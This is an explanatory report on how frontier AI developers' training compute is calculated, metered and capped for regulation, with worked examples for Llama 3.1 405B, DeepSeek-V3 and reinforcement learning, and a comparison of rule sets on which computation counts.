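# Measuring and limiting the compute, data and model weights of frontier AI developers

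## What are compute, data and weights, and why would anyone count them?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training uses two main inputs, computation (usually shortened to "compute") and data, and produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

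Governments have tied legal duties to amounts of compute since October 2023, when a US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report very large training runs. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate essays within hours of each other, both asking for limits on frontier development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable but wants the industry to slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. Both kinds of limit require a quantity that someone outside the company can check, which gives developers a second reason to count, beyond reporting to governments.

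### One model, from dataset to answer

To build a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, a developer first collects and cleans a dataset, mostly text from public web pages. Software splits the text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and developers usually measure a dataset's size in tokens. Some of the dataset may be synthetic data, which is text that another model generated. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

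The developer also chooses an architecture, the arrangement of the weights (or parameters), which start with arbitrary values. Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts the next token in many passages of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, often with the extra data needed to resume the run after a crash. A long run produces many checkpoints, and the later ones may be nearly as useful as the finished model.

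Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the figure that appears in European law, would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks. A real run would need more chips, because in practice they reach only a fraction of their peak speed, known as their utilisation.

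After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on examples of the desired behaviour and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Outside the main run, the developer also uses a good deal of computation, called R&D compute, on experiments, failed runs and internal research agents.

The last stage is inference, running the trained model to produce outputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips because the developer runs many copies at once, so the same weights can use very different amounts of compute.

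### Metering, thresholds and caps

People who talk about "compute limits" may have any of three acts in mind. Metering means recording use. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties begin, and it forbids nothing by itself. A compute cap is an amount, or a rate, that a developer may not exceed. One example of each:

- **Metering:** a developer logs the chip-hours of every job by type of work and publishes the breakdown every two weeks.
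- **Threshold:** under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model's risks.
- **Cap:** a law sets a level of training compute beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a model, apart from a multinational safety consortium.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose the metering scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and they want an outside auditor to verify each disclosure. In their sample disclosure, which uses invented figures, a company uses 64% of its compute for research and development that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Nobody could work out that split from the training compute of one model. The cap comes from the tiered proposals surveyed in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, in which the lower tiers trigger duties and the top tier is a prohibition.

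A company can measure its compute even when no threshold or cap applies. But a rule that takes effect at 10^25 FLOP can't be enforced unless someone knows how many FLOP a run has used.

The terms have also become ambiguous. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, instead of a compute cap, Amodei prefers a rule that blocks the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. OpenAI likewise wants progress past successive "capability thresholds" to depend on proof of adequate safeguards. A threshold that developers may not pass until they meet a condition is a conditional cap, even if it isn't called one, and it is much more restrictive than the threshold in the EU AI Act.

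### Why compute matters to capability

The case for watching compute begins with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. As developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, equivalent to log-perplexity for language models) falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. In the simplest form of that law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. More weights let a model represent more patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn. Both require more arithmetic, so compute can serve as a proxy for both. Models with lower loss have also tended to do better at practical tasks, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.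 How well the link between compute and capability still holds is now in dispute.

Developers have spent money on compute as if they expected the curves to hold. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Regulators can hope to track such large purchases of physical equipment.

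OpenAI's proposal would measure and limit what the compute achieves. It identifies perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared standards, but doesn't set a threshold. A developer that found a more efficient training method still couldn't use it to train a model beyond the limit.

### Four properties of compute

Many things, including talent and algorithms, matter to AI progress but aren't governable. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it combines four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute, the other inputs and the trained model on the same scale, using judgement rather than measurement.

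| Property | Compute | Data | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

Large clusters are hard to hide. In 2024 a leading one held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households, in a building that needed permits, cooling and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. A satellite photograph also cannot show which model is training inside, so a regulator depends on the owner's reports for that information.

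Excludability means that someone can deny access. The holder of a chip can cut its power or network connection, and a chip busy with one user's work is unavailable to another. Hackers may steal time on a cluster, but once the owner notices, they can stop the theft by locking the hackers out.

Counting is also fairly easy in principle, because chips come in whole numbers and have measurable speeds, memory capacities and communication rates. But companies may use several kinds of chip. Dean and Larsen's sample log lists chips designed by NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so computing a total requires converting them into a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent". Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish the conversion ratios they used.

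Concentration strengthens all three of the other properties because there are fewer sellers to check. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The market shares in Sastry and colleagues date from 2020 to 2024, but *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes a handful of firms controlling design, fabrication and the critical equipment.

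Data does worse than compute on every row. A dataset is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and copying leaves the original in place. The owner can keep it private, which earns the middling mark for excludability, but after publication only copyright, contracts and criminal law restrict who can use it, and these work poorly across borders. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which is also pure information. Tokens can be counted, but the total doesn't reflect the data's quality or type, and Heim and Koessler treat that as a reason to prefer compute, which has a single dimension. The supply of data also has no bottleneck comparable to TSMC, since everyone who writes online produces training data, as do the models themselves.

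Weights are a more mixed case. They get a high mark for concentration because only tens of organisations work at the frontier, so a regulator could easily identify the producers of frontier weights. That mark does not apply to everyone who holds a copy. A single copy runs on little hardware, so nobody can reliably find all the computers running it, and a thief who has copied the file keeps it after the owner discovers the breach. Weights get a low mark for quantifiability because, although the number of weights in a file is exact, it is only a loose guide to what the model can do and no guide to how many copies exist.

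So the argument for counting compute is largely comparative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and model capabilities are not, but objects that the policies built on this idea assume, without showing, that technical controls on hardware are feasible. Even though chips can be counted, an inspector may not be able to rely on the count against a determined evader. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets a high standard: governments could be confident that no covert, dangerous development was under way if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were doing something else. It also warns that the types of hardware usable for AI could change.

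Another objection is political. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* accepts the four properties but treats the concentration as a problem in itself, because the organisations that control the compute also decide what gets built and evaluated. A regime that relies on a few chokepoints also has some reason to keep their number small.

### A threshold as a filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. The harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope with failures.

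Small models can be dangerous too. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. Specialised scientific models like this can need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them.

A compute threshold can serve as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter", which picks out the few models that deserve a closer look and spares other developers the paperwork. Evaluations of those models then determine which safeguards they need. Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It also reflects how much a developer spends. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumption about rental prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million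 in chip time and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and start-ups. Other fields of regulation use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a large user base doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the cruder a metric is, the less burdensome and less definitive the requirement attached to it should be. Notification puts little burden on a company that the filter catches by mistake. A cap on training compute is a prohibition, which is about as definitive as a requirement gets, so it needs a stronger argument than the one that justified the thresholds.

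## How is the compute of a training run calculated?

A developer can calculate the compute of a training run in two ways. It can count the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires, or multiply the chip-time the run used by the speed the chips achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, calls these the parameter-based and hardware-based approaches. Both are approximations, because drivers and compilers change what a chip executes. Heim and Koessler also pointed out that, as of 2024, there was no standard way to measure training compute.

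### Counting the arithmetic

For a language model, the parameter method comes down to one line:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

- **C** is the training compute, in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses to process each token.
- **D** is the number of training tokens. A token that the model sees twice counts twice.

The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes its predictions. For each weight, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it needs about two million operations per token. The forward pass through the whole model takes about 2N operations per token.

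The backward pass works out how the weights should change. The training program starts from the error in the prediction and goes back through the layers, doing two calculations at each one. The first finds how much each weight contributed to the error. The second finds how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, which the program needs before it can move on to the layer below. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that each calculation takes roughly as much compute as one forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token, and the forward and backward passes together take about 6N.

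Changing the weights also takes some arithmetic, but the program does it only once per batch. For most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly released model of 2024, a batch held 16 million tokens, so this step added a negligible amount of arithmetic per token.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues consider the simple formula good enough for most training, but recommend a more detailed one if developers start training mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

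The unit is another possible source of error. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some software counts as one operation and chip makers' datasheets count as two. Mixing the conventions makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

Researchers still routinely used the formula in 2026. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a dozen models, and the results show why the number of parameters is a poor guide to compute. Qwen3-1.7B has just over half as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B but was trained on 36 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion. Its training took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as the larger model's.

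### Counting the chip-time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

**C = n × P × t × U**

- **n** is the number of chips.
- **P** is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP/s, for the number format used in the run.
- **t** is the length of the run, in seconds.
- **U** is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved.

Developers often report the product of n and t as chip-hours, and P comes from a datasheet. U is the hardest of the four to find out.

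Chips fall short of their peak for several reasons. They can often do arithmetic faster than their memory can deliver the numbers. A large model has to be split across thousands of chips, which then spend time exchanging results, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of peak performance achieved, is usually 20% to 60% for language models. Few developers publish their utilisation. Epoch AI's analysis of what has driven the growth in training compute had estimates for only 22 models, which showed a slight upward trend.

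Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilization of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, falling to 38% when Meta trained on very long texts.

A developer measures utilisation by counting how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiplying by the operations each token requires, and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. NVIDIA publishes a formula of this kind for its own benchmarks. The operations per token come from the parameter method, so the two methods are not fully independent, and miscounting those operations will cause the same error in both results.

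### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta released nearly all the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes, gives only "~15 trillion" training tokens. *Llama 3.1*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, gives a more precise figure of 15.6 trillion. That figure is probably right, since it reproduces the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Meta's paper, whereas exactly 15 trillion would give 3.6 × 10^25.

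For the hardware method, the model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, the NVIDIA chip that succeeded the A100. That would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta uses to report its utilisation.

| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple parameter formula | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 |
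| Detailed operation count | As above, allowing for attention and text length | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.38 | 4.17 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | Same, × 0.41 | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | Same, × 0.43 | 4.72 × 10^25 |

The middle hardware figure is about 19% higher than the simple formula's result. Attention explains some of this difference. Erben and colleagues' detailed count in the second row, which accounts for about 5% of the training using texts of 131,000 tokens, is 6% or 7% higher than the simple formula's result.

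Most of the rest is probably time when the chips were reserved but not training. During one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta's engineers reported effective training time "higher than 90%" of elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the stoppages, and the stoppages took the full 10%, the middle hardware figure falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the same as the detailed count.

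The match is this close partly by luck, because Meta doesn't split the chip-hours between pretraining and later stages, and the utilisation changed during the run. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on any of these figures, so the choice of method would matter only for a model close to the threshold.

Experts disagree about which method should be the default. Heim and Koessler recommend counting operations. Epoch AI also prefers this method when it has the necessary details, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing the utilisation. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommend the hardware method for regulators. It works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the model's design or dataset size, which are often trade secrets. Comparing the results of both methods can also help expose a false figure.

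### Models that use only some of their weights

A dense model such as Llama 3.1 uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active parameters.

The difference can be very large. In its technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek gives its V3 model 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The two possible sums are:

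- **Active parameters (correct):** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- **All parameters (wrong):** 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, instead of only those active for each token, gives a compute figure 18 times too high. That figure would put the model at six times the EU threshold, when its pretraining used about a third of the threshold. V3 has about 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but its pretraining took less than a tenth of the compute. The hardware method avoids this mistake because the chips do no arithmetic for idle experts.

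### Number formats, zeros and frozen weights

Chips can store numbers with more or fewer binary digits, or bits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8.

The number format determines the peak speed P in the hardware method but doesn't affect the parameter formula. Using the FP8 peak for Llama 3.1 405B by mistake, with the same 41% utilisation, would give 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the correct figure. Runs that mix formats are harder to calculate, because jobs in different formats may share the same chips. If nobody can separate those jobs, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

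*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, counts an FP8 operation the same as an FP32 operation. This seems reasonable for comparing capabilities because, according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same total FLOP. But counting this way also means a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 can reach a given FLOP threshold in about half the chip-time, if utilisation doesn't fall.

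Some developers force a fixed share of the weights to be zero. NVIDIA's version zeroes half of them in a regular pattern, and its chips can skip multiplications by those zeros. The parameter method should then count only the non-zero weights. In the hardware method, an estimator could again take the wrong peak speed from the datasheet. NVIDIA also lists a higher speed that assumes this pattern, and using it for ordinary training would make the total too large.

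Frozen weights are weights that the developer leaves unchanged during training, for example when adding image recognition to a finished language model. The program still uses them in the forward pass, and it still has to pass the error back through them to reach the weights being trained. It can skip only the calculation of how each frozen weight should change, so each frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six.

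The formulas are harder to apply to very low-precision training. BitNet, an experimental design, reduces weights to about one bit, which replaces most of the multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16. They divide 6 by 38.3 because a conventional multiplication and addition use 38.3 times as much energy as their BitNet equivalents. But a count of operations would fall by much less than a factor of 38, because BitNet still performs an addition for most weights. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations actually performed, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.16.

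The total also depends on which operations are counted. Heim and Koessler prefer to count all operations, both integer and floating-point. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a developer training with integer arithmetic could argue that its operations don't count.

### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining the text already exists. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its own training material. It makes many attempts at each problem, and a grader scores them before the training program updates the weights. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, at about 2N. Training on that token afterwards costs the usual 6N. If G is the number of tokens generated and f is the fraction of them used in the update, then:

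**C ≈ (2 + 6f) × N × G**

A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems before each update. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, that is 80 million tokens, which take 2 × 100 billion × 80 million = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP to generate. The compute needed for the update itself depends on how many of the attempts the developer trains on.

| Attempts used per problem | Generation (FLOP) | Update (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Share spent on generation |
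| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 4.8 × 10^19 | 6.4 × 10^19 | 25% |
| Best 4 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 57% |
| Best 1 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.3 × 10^19 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 84% |

In the last row, a developer who applied 6ND only to the tokens used for training would leave out more than four-fifths of the arithmetic. Keeping one attempt in 16 is plausible. For Llama 3, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and used a scoring model to select which to fine-tune on. That technique is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it has the same imbalance between tokens generated and tokens used for training.

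The sum leaves out some of the compute. Many training recipes run a frozen copy of the original model over the attempts to stop the new model from drifting too far from it, which adds another 2N per token. The grader may also be a large model that uses compute of its own. Whether all of this counts toward a model's official total is a legal question.

How much reinforcement learning adds to the total depends mostly on how much text the model generates. With all 16 attempts used, 10,000 updates of the invented model would take 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning would add about 7%. If the attempts were 50,000 tokens long, as they might be for hard problems that need long reasoning, it would add about 71%, and including attention would raise that figure further.

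Older kinds of post-training used very little compute by comparison. Erben and colleagues estimated the compute used to tune Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The tuning used 150 million tokens, at 6N FLOP per token for training and 2N for the frozen copy of the model, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in total. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining. The estimate excludes the compute used to generate the answers.

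The hardware method counts generation automatically, as long as it happens on the developer's own chips. If the grader is another company's model, reached over the internet, the developer can't see how much chip-time it uses. Utilisation is also a problem, because the model generates each attempt one token at a time, so chips often wait for data from memory and run well below the speed they reach in pretraining.

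Suppose that, in the first row of the table, the chips reach 10% of their peak while generating and 40% while updating. Generation would then take 57% of the chip-time, although it is only a quarter of the arithmetic, and average utilisation would be about 23%. An estimate from chip-hours that assumed 40% throughout would overstate the compute by 75%. A reliable hardware estimate therefore needs separate utilisation figures for generation and updating.

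### Estimating a closed model from outside

Most frontier developers now publish neither the size of their models nor the length of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate these inputs. Epoch AI uses the same two formulas and makes assumptions where figures are missing. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, its 2020 image model, took about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and a 16-bit format, which a large company was likely to use, and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

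When even less information is available, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It collects models whose compute and scores are both known, then fits an S-shaped curve for each test, showing how scores rise with compute. It uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score, and combines the results from many tests with whatever is known about the developer's chips.

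This assumes that the closed model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to draw the curve. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI compared them only with models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. A developer with better methods than its rivals would still appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because the estimates are already based on that relationship.

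Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence levels, which it treats as 90% intervals:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way. The developer has published the details, or the only gap is a routine one such as utilisation.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10. Something more important is ambiguous, such as the number format.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 31. The estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported facts.

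The last range is too wide for most regulatory purposes. For a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would run from about 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27, so the estimate couldn't establish whether the model had passed the EU threshold. The estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is speculative because Epoch AI had to infer the model's hardware and training time from second-hand reports.

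Epoch AI's guide contains no estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026. Such an estimate would probably be harder to make than the one for GPT-4, because an outsider would also need to know how many attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning and how many of them the developer used. An outsider can't work out the compute from test scores, because better data or a more efficient training method can also improve a model.

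## Which computation should count towards a model's total?

Suppose a company trains a large model, uses it to write training text for a smaller one, abandons two versions of the smaller model and sells the third. The company can calculate the compute used in each step by counting operations or chip-time. It then has to decide which steps count towards the total for the model it sells, and the published rules differ on this.

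The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published the earliest of four rule sets in May 2024, an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* followed in July 2025, with an annex on training compute. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They therefore matter more in practice than the other three rule sets.

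Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but its proposals are their own and differ from the Commission's final text in several places. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles that are not tied to any law. They and the Forum both have an interest in how compute is regulated. The Forum represents the companies whose compute regulators want to measure. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also funds his two co-authors.

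Each rule set has a different default:

- The Frontier Model Forum counts the operations that trained the model, and defines a model as a system that the developer trained end to end, at least in part.
- The European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It uses this broad count for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a narrower one, covering only compute that directly updates the weights, for smaller models.
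- Erben and colleagues count computation that updates the final weights or that depends on the state of the model during training.
- Casper and colleagues count all the compute that the developer spends upstream of the final system.

Sources disagree about whether to count calculations repeated to save memory. During the forward pass, a program stores many intermediate results for use in the backward pass. To save memory, it can delete some of them and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass this way raises the arithmetic from 6N to 8N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. The Forum and the Commission exclude the repeated work because it doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would count it because the chips performed those operations and developers can exploit every exclusion.

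### The Joint Research Centre study's tests

When it is unclear whether a technique's computation should count, Erben and colleagues include it if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. They leave out work whose products could just as well train another model, for the same reason that nobody counts the effort of writing the books in a dataset.

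AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. The search didn't change any weights, but it produced positions that suited the program's skill at that moment and would have been worth much less to another model, so the search should count towards AlphaGo Zero's total. A rule that counted only weight updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

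Tülu 405B, the retuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, is a less obvious case. Several outside models and Tülu itself wrote the answers for its preference tuning, and another capable model graded them. A frozen copy of Tülu then calculated the probability of each answer.

Under the study's tests, the computation used to produce the prompts, answers, grades and pairs doesn't count towards the model's total, since any developer could reuse them. Computing the frozen copy's probabilities counts because they are useless for training a different model. Computing these probabilities and updating the weights takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the base model.

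That is small enough to ignore under the study's 20% significance test. A developer may certify that its minor operations together used less than 20% of the total and then skip the detailed tracking. The 20% comes from a comparison of 23 models for which both estimation methods were available. The two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two, which lies within a factor of about 1.18 of each, and they rounded that up to 20%. (Their annex says harmonic mean instead, but for Llama 3.1 405B the choice changes the result by less than 1%.)

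The test may save little paperwork, because a developer can't know that its minor operations stay below 20% without estimating them. It could also let a project with a full count of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP leave out 19% and report 9.7 × 10^25, which is below a 10^26 threshold. Erben and colleagues think errors of this size are tolerable because thresholds are set a factor of ten apart, but that spacing is little help to a regulator dealing with a model close to a threshold.

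Small amounts of compute can also matter. Preference tuning raised Tülu's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities. They would therefore let the regulator require developers to count the compute used for any technique that looks risky, whatever the amount.

### Teacher models

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student on those outputs. Everyone counts the student's training. The teacher's training is the largest item in dispute.

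Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train a teacher model towards its student's total, to close what they call the "distillation loophole". Otherwise, a developer could use a great deal of compute to train a teacher, keep it private, and sell a student that appears to have needed little. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on outputs of its stronger R1 model. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1.

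According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines also counted compute from teacher models. The final text explicitly excludes the training of "parent" models, and the Commission gives no reason in the annex. The Forum's brief has no rule on distillation, but Casper and colleagues read its focus on end-to-end training as excluding the teacher.

Erben and colleagues give reasons for leaving out the teacher's training compute. Nobody can reliably measure how much of a student's ability came from its teacher, or convert that share into FLOP. One teacher may also have many students, and adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's total would make ten modest models look like ten frontier models. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, as in the distillation campaigns that developers reported in 2026, the student's developer may not know how much compute the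 teacher's training used.

These are good objections to counting all of a teacher's compute towards every student's total. But counting none of it is also hard to defend, since the student may be much more capable than its own training compute suggests. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* makes the wider point that existing metrics miss some uses of compute that matter for performance. If the developer never releases the teacher, the teacher's compute may not appear in any total that a regulator sees.

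Erben and colleagues count the computation used to run the teacher when it provides "soft labels", its probabilities for each possible next token, but not when it writes ordinary text. They regard soft labels as specific to the student's training, which is debatable because a developer could store a fixed teacher's probabilities for a fixed dataset and use them to train several students. They list distillation as an unsolved problem.

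### Synthetic data and purchased outputs

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate synthetic data, including those for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

Generating training data can take a lot of computation. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one sample in ten, leaving a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. Generation takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while training a second model of the same size on the finished dataset takes 6 × 10^24.

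Erben and colleagues would not count any of this compute if the data is reusable. A synthetic dataset keeps its value after the run and can train other models, just as human writing can, and an auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. The researchers also note that the compute per useful sample varies with how many samples the developer rejects. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, used 17 different models, many of them closed, so nobody outside the companies involved could work out how much compute it took to generate.

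The rejection problem is less serious for a developer that generates its own data, because its logs record the chip-hours used, however many samples it kept. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their position also conflicts with the EU AI Act, since recital 111, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the total.

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This gives a company slightly over a threshold an odd incentive to publish its synthetic dataset, since doing so could bring it below the threshold. Casper and colleagues count data creation in general, and their exemption for open resources would not cover a dataset the company had just released itself.

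A company can also buy text from another company's model. The Commission's rule covers any synthetic data that isn't public, so on a plain reading it applies to purchased text too. Erben and colleagues worry about treating a company that generates data differently from one that buys it, so they would count neither. Casper and colleagues count both.

The buyer doesn't know how many operations the seller's chips performed, but Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute. At about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, $2 million of purchased text represents about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is very rough, because the seller's price also includes profit and some of the cost of training its model.

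For this reason, Casper and colleagues want a separate spending threshold that would apply whether or not the developer reached the compute threshold. An auditor can check an invoice even when the compute behind it is unknown. The compute threshold would cover projects that save money by using machine-written data instead of paying people to write it.

### Abandoned experiments

Developers train many versions of a model that they never release. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the compute used for these versions out of the total because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the lessons from a failed version to the insights every developer takes from earlier research. The European Commission excludes compute that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating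 synthetic data.

Casper and colleagues object that this lets a developer hide a substantial part of its work. They would count all the computation the developer used for the project, though they accept that it is unclear how to count basic research, since its results may benefit several models.

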